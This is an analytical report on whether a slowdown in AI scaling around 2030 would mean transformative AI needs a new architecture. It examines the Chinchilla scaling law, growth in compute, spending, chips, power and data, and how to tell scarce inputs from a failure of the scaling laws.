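# Whether transformative AI will need new architectures if scaling slows

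## The argument for a new architecture and the terms it uses

Most leading AI systems are large language models, which learn to predict text and use that skill to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. Nearly all of them share one basic design, or architecture, called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Since then, developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that describe how much a given increase helps. A common forecast is that progress will slow around 2030 and that the slowdown will expose the limits of these laws. Transformative AI would then not arrive until someone developed a new architecture, which might happen after institutions had stopped preparing for it.

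Transformative AI means AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, traces the term to a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Forecasters often quantify it, for example as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. The review uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Unlike transformative AI, AGI is defined by what it can do rather than by its effects, which can lag by decades. American manufacturing, for example, took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains.

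As of December 2026, AI progress is speeding up. *AI Scenarios 2030* (British Government Office for Science, 2026) reports that the length of the software tasks that leading models complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists among recent AI results a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. It also lists the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

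### The four claims

The forecast joins four claims, and each can fail while the others stand:

1. Progress in AI slows around 2030.
2. The slowdown shows that scaling laws have reached their limit.
3. The abilities that AI still lacks need a new architecture.
4. The breakthrough comes late and finds institutions unprepared.

The case for a slowdown rests mainly on money and data. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot sustain the current growth of computing power beyond about 2029 unless AI achieves transformative commercial success by then. Without that success, repeating this decade's increase in training compute would take until about 2050. Epoch AI's *AI 2030*, by contrast, forecasts that exponential growth in computing power, investment and data will probably continue to 2030. The Government Office for Science sets out five scenarios, two of which have progress slowing, and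 does not assign a likelihood to any of them.

Even if progress slows, the cause may lie outside the scaling laws. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, describes a plateau in which good data runs short and investors withdraw. A fictional leading company then stakes everything on one training run with five times the compute of any public model. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains, and the industry concludes that scaling laws have hit a ceiling. But in that story data and money had already run short, and either shortage would slow progress even if the scaling laws held exactly.

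In the other ending, the same run succeeds, helped by a new training method that mixes next-word prediction with trial and error. Nothing in the story requires a new architecture. Policymakers treat the result as an isolated success and largely overlook what it implies, which illustrates the fourth claim. A scenario shows only that such a sequence is coherent. The RAND review itself provides some evidence that planners neglect this case. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that sustained stagnation would change the strategic picture, but they do not develop that scenario.

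The breakthrough might also come quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that says something will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance would be nine more years. In the usual form of the rule, the chance of waiting longer than *t* years is 9/(9 + *t*), which gives a 25% chance of the advance within three years. The essay adds that laboratories already have the computing power to train a new design at full size, whereas the transformer's early years were spent mostly on scaling up. One or two past intervals are too little evidence to predict when an invention will arrive, but the estimate is a reason not to be confident of a long delay. Sarma and colleagues describe some sceptics who doubt that the breakthrough will come quickly. These sceptics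 suspect that current systems cannot make the conceptual leaps a replacement would need, so the search would depend on human researchers.

### How developers build a language model

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that it represents as lists of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the current token with every earlier one, weights each by its relevance, and combines their information according to these weights. Further computations transform the result before it goes to the next layer. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

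Pretraining is the first training stage, in which the model learns to predict each next token in large amounts of text or other data. The loss measures its error, and is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually followed. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in the network, to reduce the loss. Training compute is the total arithmetic needed to repeat this process over trillions of tokens, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

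Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, usually follows. Developers give the pretrained model tasks, often ones whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests. The model makes many attempts, and training raises the probability of the steps that led to success. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the stages after general pretraining, which often consist of such tasks and carefully chosen data, have started to use as much compute as pretraining, and more.

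Developers then normally freeze the parameters and release the model. They can still improve its answers by increasing inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses when it runs. For example, the model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce several attempts and select the best.

### Architecture and paradigm

An architecture is the structure of a model's network, meaning which computations it performs and how information and memory pass between them. A paradigm is the broader approach to building a system, including what it learns from, how it is trained, and whether it keeps learning in use. Replacing attention with a different way of storing earlier tokens would change the architecture, whereas letting a transformer keep adjusting its parameters after release would change the paradigm and could leave the architecture as it is.

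Many people who call for a "new architecture" want a new way of learning. The *Transformer* article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* separates critics who blame the structure of language models from critics who blame their training. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, blames both. He wants networks that predict abstract summaries of a scene instead of individual words or pixels, and he wants them to learn by acting. The article gives efficient learning as an example of what is missing: a teenager can learn to drive in about 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes inexplicable mistakes. That gap could come from the network, the training method, or abilities the teenager inherited through evolution.

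The paradigm has also changed considerably in recent years without a new architecture. Astral Codex Ten's list of landmarks includes two since the transformer: reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2022, which turned text predictors into chatbots, and long chains of reasoning in 2024. Both changed how developers trained or ran transformers without replacing them.

Genewein and colleagues define the boundary differently. They call an improvement an evolution of the current paradigm if a large research community is already pursuing it with leading models. Examples include longer memory and learning that continues after release. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely novel architectures or optimisation procedures. They think there is fairly broad agreement that today's recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI and that some of the evolutions will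 be necessary. A researcher can therefore accept that something important is missing and still reject the claim that only a new architecture can supply it.

### What a scaling law predicts

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 transformers, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

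L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by limited training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The 2022 fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

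Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND, so a fixed budget forces a choice between a larger model and more data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the best split by writing D in terms of C and N, differentiating the loss with respect to N, and setting the result to zero. At this split, both penalties are proportional to C raised to the power −αβ/(α + β). With the 2022 exponents, this power is −(0.34 × 0.28)/0.62, or about −0.154. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 2.8 times as large and trains on about 3.5 times as much data. The reducible loss, which is the sum of the two penalties, falls by about 30%, since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70.

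The table applies the formula starting from the training budget of Chinchilla and assumes the best split at every step. Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their results, and the law is named after it.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's budget, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.24 | 1.93 |
| 10 times as much | 0.17 | 1.86 |
| 100 times as much | 0.12 | 1.81 |
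| 1,000 times as much | 0.08 | 1.77 |

A power law has no built-in end point, so the table could continue indefinitely. Each further cut of the same percentage in the reducible loss multiplies the compute needed by the same factor. A 30% cut takes ten times the compute, and halving the loss takes about 90 times. The law therefore predicts diminishing returns. For instance, the training run with five times the compute in the plateau scenario should lower the reducible loss by only about 22%, so a modest gain from it would not be evidence that the law had failed.

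These figures depend heavily on the exponents. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the original fit was poor, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own exponents, about 0.348 and 0.366, imply that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 34%, and that halving it takes about 50 times the compute. The correction doesn't change the form of the law, but it shows how much a small error in an exponent matters over a long extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curvature in their results, and their largest models were far smaller than many that followed.

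The formula predicts pretraining loss and has no term for reinforcement learning or inference compute, both of which developers now use. Companies also don't always want the split that minimises loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train some small models on far more data than the formula recommends because small models are cheap to run.

The constants also depend on the training recipe, which better methods can improve. Chinchilla, for example, clearly outperformed Gopher using the same training compute. It had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but was trained on four times as much data. Developers had been making their models too large for the data they used, and they could fix this by dividing the compute budget better between parameters and tokens, without a new architecture.

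### Whether scaling continues and whether it suffices

Sarma and colleagues distinguish two questions that arguments about scaling often merge. The first is whether more compute will keep producing gains at the largest scales, and the second is whether the abilities that scaling delivers will ever be enough for general intelligence. The Chinchilla formula helps answer only the first, and only for loss, since it does not predict which abilities appear at a loss of 1.81 or 1.77.

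The RAND review then groups the answers into two camps: scaling continues and is enough, or it reaches a plateau and falls short. This grouping leaves out two mixed positions that matter for the forecast. One is that scaling may continue but not be enough. A critic such as LeCun can accept that larger models keep improving and still deny that they will reach human-level AI. The need for a new design would then not depend on any slowdown around 2030.

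Frontier progress may also stall only after models have become capable enough to change the economy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At fourfold a year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They expect cheap and plentiful cognitive work to have wide effects even if the best models improve little, although tasks that still need people could become bottlenecks. It is uncertain whether these effects would rival those of the industrial revolution, but they could begin without a new architecture.

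To settle whether scaling is enough, Sarma and colleagues would check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more can handle genuinely unfamiliar problems. Better loss curves would not settle the question, because both sides expect further gains on benchmarks.

This report tests the four claims in an order based on how they depend on one another. It starts with the supply of computing power and data, which determines whether a slowdown is likely at all. It then covers what a slowdown would prove and how to tell scarce inputs from a failure of the scaling laws. The claim about architecture follows, and it depends on which abilities are still missing, how researchers find and test new designs, and what the present candidates can do. The claim about whether institutions are prepared comes last because the warning they can expect depends on how a breakthrough would arrive.

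## Whether the growth of computing power and data will slow around 2030

Forecasts often focus on 2030 because several trends behind recent AI progress cannot continue at their present pace much beyond it. The cost of the largest training systems has more than doubled each year, training runs have lasted longer, and datasets have grown much faster than people produce text. Each trend began from a small base and will reach its own limit sometime between 2027 and the early 2030s. Company plans also become vague after 2028. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 study by the research organisation Epoch AI for Google DeepMind, found spending plans that matched the trend up to 2028 and relied on extrapolation after that. None of these limits would stop growth outright, so the important questions are how much growth will slow and when.

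### If spending stops growing

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov compares the chip systems developers use to train successive leading models. The last row extends the trend.

| Year | Training system | Speed (FLOP per second) | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips (GPT-4) | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | About 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
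| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | Projection | 1.5 × 10²² | $140 billion |

From 2022 to 2026 the speed rises about 160-fold, or 3.55 times a year. It rises because each year developers spend about 2.35 times as much on the largest system, and better chips raise price-performance, the computing power that a dollar buys, about 1.4 times. Nesov calls the $140 billion system of 2028 borderline plausible. On the same trend the 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which he thinks probably can't happen unless AI has crossed important capability thresholds by then.

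Six years of growth at 3.55 times a year multiply compute by 3.55⁶, or about 2,000. If spending on each system then stays at $140 billion, compute grows only as price-performance improves, by 1.4 times a year. Another 2,000-fold increase takes ln 2,000 divided by ln 1.4, or about 22.5 years, which is how Nesov arrives at 2050.

The date depends heavily on the assumption that spending stops growing. If spending grew by 20% a year after 2028, compute would grow by a factor of 1.68 a year and the same increase would take under 15 years, although the final system would cost about $2 trillion. Price-performance might also improve more slowly than Nesov assumes. Memory, which has become scarce, now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* (2026) reports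 that an analyst at the research firm Gartner expects that high memory prices could persist into 2030.

Readers of Nesov's essay also objected that chip prices include large profit margins, which would shrink once demand stopped outrunning supply. One commenter estimated that this could cut the cost of a data centre by 30–60%. Nesov replied that a saving of about 60% would happen only once and would shorten the 22.5 years by 2.8. If the saving came before 2030, it would speed up this decade's growth and make the later slowdown sharper.

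A second commenter started from the supply of chips instead of the budget, and calculated training compute from chip performance per square millimetre, the total chip area that factories produce, and the share of that area used by one training run. This commenter expected performance to grow 1.2 times a year over the longer term and production 1.3 times, with the share constant. Compute would then grow 1.56 times a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Both methods imply a marked slowdown, but their estimates of its length differ by more than five years.

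### Whether AI can earn enough to pay for more

Nesov's forecast depends on a commercial shortfall by 2029, which looks less likely given revenue in 2026 than it did when he wrote. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) adds together the annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic. The total was $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. The sum is imprecise because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

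Spread over five years, the $770 billion system of 2030 would cost about $154 billion a year before interest, electricity and staff. Even if the two companies' combined revenue only doubled each year from August 2026, it would reach $420 billion a year by August 2028. That could pay for one such system, though each company would want its own and would also have to pay for serving customers. *AI in 2030* assumed that revenue would triple each year, and so far it has grown faster than that.

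Growth shows some signs of slowing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue as $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third. Quarterly revenue growth fell from about 150% to about 45%. But 45% a quarter is still more than fourfold growth in a year, and a shortage of computing power may be holding sales back. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. Both estimates are uncertain, especially the first.

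Anthropic has already committed itself to much of this growth. Its long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, about half of it due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver. Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace would be about $67 billion a year, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that customers can leave at any time. Such contracts make a slowdown before 2028 less likely, because suppliers are already building the capacity, but they would also make a later fall in demand more damaging.

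Investors have so far been willing to lend ahead of revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt to a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Most of the money came from institutional investors, and two suppliers, Google and Broadcom, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. Investors charged 5.75% interest on a group of loans that Broadcom supported and 8.5% on a group that it did not, although the second group was also later in line for repayment. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, but the arrangement depends on suppliers that would also be hurt by a fall in AI demand.

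The large technology companies that build most data centres are closer to their financial limits. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, more than double the figure a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), which took these figures from company filings, also reports that 52% of fund managers surveyed in November expected at least one such company to announce a spending cut within six months. The investment bank Jefferies thinks the spending cycle may already have peaked, according to The Tribune's *AI investment cycle may have peaked, Jefferies warns* (2026).

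A forecast by the bank UBS comes close to Nesov's scenario. UBS expects AI capital spending of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* (2026). Growth would fall from 40% in 2027 to about 7% in 2028. But Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026) reports that analysts have raised their forecasts of 2027 spending at five large companies by 183% on average, compared with a usual revision of 33%. Revisions this large make UBS's nearly flat forecast for 2028 weak evidence that spending will level off.

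### Chip production

Leading developers have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. At those rates, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

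More recent data shorten this period. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Suppose the world's total stock also grows 2.5-fold a year while the two companies' capacity keeps growing fourfold. A 20% share at the end of 2025 would then double in about 18 months and reach 100% by mid-2029. Google, Meta and many others need chips too, so the two companies' growth has to slow before then unless production speeds up.

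Speeding up production is difficult. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the scarce inputs in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins memory and processors into one unit. Money also becomes a constraint again once the leading developers can no longer take share from others, because fourfold growth would then require the whole industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It does not predict a "wall" in 2029, because even flat spending would add chips every year, each generation of chips would improve, and developers could keep training new models.

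### Power and construction time

Electricity limits the size of a training run as well as the number of data centres. *AI in 2030* projects that the largest runs will need about 10 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, which only the largest power plants generate. OpenAI's data centres had a total capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and the company expects a "low double-digit" figure in 2027. Developers can ease the problem, at a cost, by spreading one training run over several sites or by generating power off the grid with gas generators or with solar farms and batteries. *The finances of AI* puts the upfront cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, so 10 GW would cost about $380 billion at present prices.

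Size also affects how long construction takes. In September 2025 Epoch AI built an argument on lead time, the period between planning an AI project and putting the resulting model to use. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are so uncertain. They prefer to pay for a smaller step, watch what it earns, and then decide on the next. But each step takes longer than the last:

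| What the company must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

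Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that this was growing by a factor of about 2.2 a year. If that growth continued, it would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

The size of this delay is less certain than the two dates suggest. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. But when discussing a weaker effect, Epoch AI writes that the increase might be only 4 months "instead of 8 months", which implies a different central estimate. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes less than two tenfold steps, so one extra year for each would explain under two of the five years. Epoch AI says that the delays accumulate as compute grows, but gives no formula for this. The direction of the effect is therefore easier to accept than the date of 2035.

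Epoch AI considers several ways companies could shorten the wait. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas a project of that size usually takes one to two years. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money, and investors might learn to judge returns from benchmarks without waiting for a product. Anthropic's loans suggest that some investors already commit money well before they see returns, which weakens the part of the argument about caution. Physical delays are harder to avoid. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 (2026) reported in *微軟資本支出低於預期*.

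Spending through late 2026 does not yet show the slowdown that longer lead times should cause. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, both above the 2.2-fold rate in the lead-time estimate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Most of these projects, however, fall in the middle rows of the table. New chip factories have the longest delays, and the effect of those delays would appear only towards the end of the decade.

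### How long a training run can last

Developers have also increased training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI found that the duration of leading training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Longer runs account for most of the difference between two common estimates of growth. Nesov's estimate, a factor of 3.55 a year, covers only the speed of the hardware, while training compute has grown by a factor of about 5 a year, which is roughly 3.55 × 1.4.

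Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth of training compute. A company that waits before starting a run can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run may produce a worse model than one that starts later and finishes sooner. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that leading developers will reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

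Edelman, who leads Epoch AI's data team, discussed the length of training runs in a 2025 podcast with Sevilla, who leads Epoch AI. She thought three to six months was more reasonable than a longer run, because companies want time to turn a trained model into a product. Without longer runs, she expected training compute to grow 2.5 to 3 times a year. Developers could keep it growing five times a year for a year or two by using whole clusters for one run, but she doubted they would. This slowdown would come from scheduling decisions, so it would happen even if money, chips and power remained plentiful.

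### When human text runs out

Training compute is useful only if developers have enough data to train on. *AI in 2030* estimates that there are 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens of public text written by people. Datasets for language models have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, and the study finds that the largest runs could use all of this text before 2030. New writing will not close the gap because, as *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out, the amount of data on the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially.

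Nesov expects the shortage to come sooner because many developers now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network processes each token. This saves compute, but making the best use of a given compute budget then takes more data. For a model that activates one parameter in 32, he estimates about 240 training tokens for each active parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. Training compute is still roughly C = 6ND, where N is now the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Setting D = 240N gives D = √(40C).

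By this formula, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which Nesov thought possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens. The 2028 system could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and would need about 1,400 trillion tokens. Two 2025 models, Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, trained on 36 and 40 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, including much that developers would filter out.

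Repeating the data helps for a while. Nesov cites a 2023 experiment in which up to about five passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, and up to 15 were still somewhat useful. Five passes over 40 trillion tokens would supply half of what the 2026 run needs. The 2028 run would need 14 passes over 100 trillion, which he doubts would work well. A commenter objected that the experiment used datasets of under one trillion tokens. Much larger collections may already contain the same ideas many times in different words, so further passes might teach the model less. Training methods can also be adapted to scarce data. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes earlier work that got much more out of limited text by using stronger penalties against overfitting and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models.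 That work also transferred most of the ensembles' benefit to much smaller models.

The other replies concern new kinds of data. *AI in 2030* estimates that images, audio and video might expand the public stock tenfold or more, although it is uncertain how much such data improves the abilities developers want. Models can also produce synthetic data. To train its R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek started with human-written problems that had checkable answers, an estimated tens of millions of tokens in total, and generated trillions of tokens from them for reinforcement learning.

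The volume of synthetic data is no longer a serious constraint. *Is a compute crunch coming?* cites an estimate that AI services worldwide process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. Most of these are input, but assuming eight input tokens for every output token, models still generate more than 4 quadrillion tokens a quarter, several times the highest estimate for all public human text. It is uncertain whether training on such data can give a model knowledge that its predecessor lacked. Checking answers helps in mathematics and programming, but many other subjects have no reliable test. Human text will probably run short before 2030, but this need not stop training compute from growing.

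### How the 2024 forecast for 2030 has held up

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Power, with training spread over several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
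| Delays as signals pass through chips and networks | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible. It projected that power would be the first limit and chips the second, but did not determine whether companies would pay for such a run.

Two years later, the study's forecasts for power and chips look sound and in places cautious. The study expected American data centres to have about 30 GW available for AI by 2030. By July 2026 AI computing already drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The study's middle estimate for chips was that the equivalent of 100 million H100s would be available for training. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million in total by the end of 2025, and at 2.5-fold annual growth the world's stock would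 pass 100 million before the end of 2027. The study also identified packaging and high-bandwidth memory as the tightest constraints on chip production, which was correct for 2025.

It is harder to tell whether training runs themselves are on schedule, because leading companies now publish little about them. The largest run known to Epoch AI trained xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, and used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest run would have to grow about threefold a year from there to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. Edelman expected growth of 2.5 to about 3 times a year after runs stop getting longer, and the lower rate would give about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Growth could slow considerably from its earlier rate of fivefold a year and still bring training compute close to the 2024 forecast.

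The main uncertainty is now how much companies can afford to build, rather than how much they are able to build. UBS lists several developments that could mark a turning point in AI investment, including a clear slowdown in AI developers' revenue, idle cloud capacity, and larger investments that fail to produce correspondingly better models. UBS would also reconsider its forecast if an efficiency breakthrough sharply reduced the need for compute, in which case spending would fall because AI was progressing well.

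### The delay before slower compute becomes visible

Even if compute growth falls sharply by 2029, users may not notice for some time. Developers need time to learn to use a much larger system, and a model takes months to train and prepare for release, so Edelman would add about a year to her estimates. Researchers can also keep improving algorithms on the chips they already have, though with diminishing returns.

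One commenter on Nesov's essay expected progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032. They guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. A slowdown would therefore be visible in chip orders and construction plans well before it was visible in new models.

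## How to tell scarce inputs from a limit of the scaling laws

A slowdown in AI progress around 2030 would not prove that scaling laws had reached their limit, though many people would take it that way. It could have at least four causes, and only one is a failure of the laws. For example, progress could slow because no one will pay for more compute, which a scaling law cannot predict.

### Four causes and the signs they leave

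| Cause | Loss at a given level of compute | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs grow more slowly | Stays on the old curve | Improve more slowly, in step with compute |
| The scaling law fails | Rises above the old curve | Probably improve less than compute would predict |
| Lower loss stops bringing useful abilities | Stays on the old curve | Stop improving, even on new and harder tests |
| The benchmark runs out of room | Stays on the old curve | Keep improving on harder tests while old scores bunch near the maximum |

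Slower growth in compute can sharply slow progress even if the scaling law still holds. With the Chinchilla exponents, compute growth of five times a year cuts the reducible loss by about 22% a year. The cut falls to 13% at 2.5 times a year, the low end of Edelman's forecast, and to 5% at 1.4 times a year, Nesov's rate once spending stops growing. A plot of loss against date would bend sharply, but every model would still lie on the same curve in a plot of loss against compute.

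If the law failed, models' losses would lie above the curve on that second plot. A shortage of data can have the same effect. Suppose developers trained ever larger models on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula's data term would stay at 0.16, so no increase in size could push the reducible loss below that. At 100 times Chinchilla's compute, the reducible loss would be about 0.18, compared with 0.12 for the best split between parameters and tokens. The models' losses would lie above the curve even though they matched what the formula predicts for that amount of data.

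To test the scaling law itself, a developer would keep one training recipe, fit the formula to small models, and check whether it predicts the largest model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. Switching to a better recipe partway through would lower the loss and could hide a failure of the law. Even a confirmed failure would not prove that the architecture was responsible, because the cause might be the quality of the data or the algorithm that adjusts the parameters.

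Lower loss might also stop bringing useful abilities. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, lists the abilities that appeared as loss fell on one set of test data. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps, and models below 0.8 brought major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. No formula links the two, so developers can only learn whether a further drop in loss brings new abilities by testing the models that achieve it.

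Finally, benchmark scores can stop rising because they have reached the test's practical maximum. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores level off near 93% however good the models become.

### What the published loss figures show

Telling scarce inputs from a failed scaling law requires loss figures, which leading developers rarely publish. But in November 2026 OpenAI released the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156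 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again after a slow period that would have looked like persuasive evidence of a limit of the scaling laws. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from reasoning and post-training. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes the renewed improvement in pretraining mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

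*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) says the figures confirm its title. They do show that loss is still falling. But OpenAI's graph plots loss against release date, so it cannot show whether the models lie on, above or below a curve fitted to compute. The graph's shape is also somewhat doubtful, because the test sample is small and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4. If it did not correct for this, the change alone could have raised the loss per token and hidden some of the early improvement.

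### How time horizons respond to slower compute

Loss is hard to obtain, so most public arguments about the pace of progress rely on measures of ability. The best known is the time horizon, which Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR first times skilled people on software tasks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

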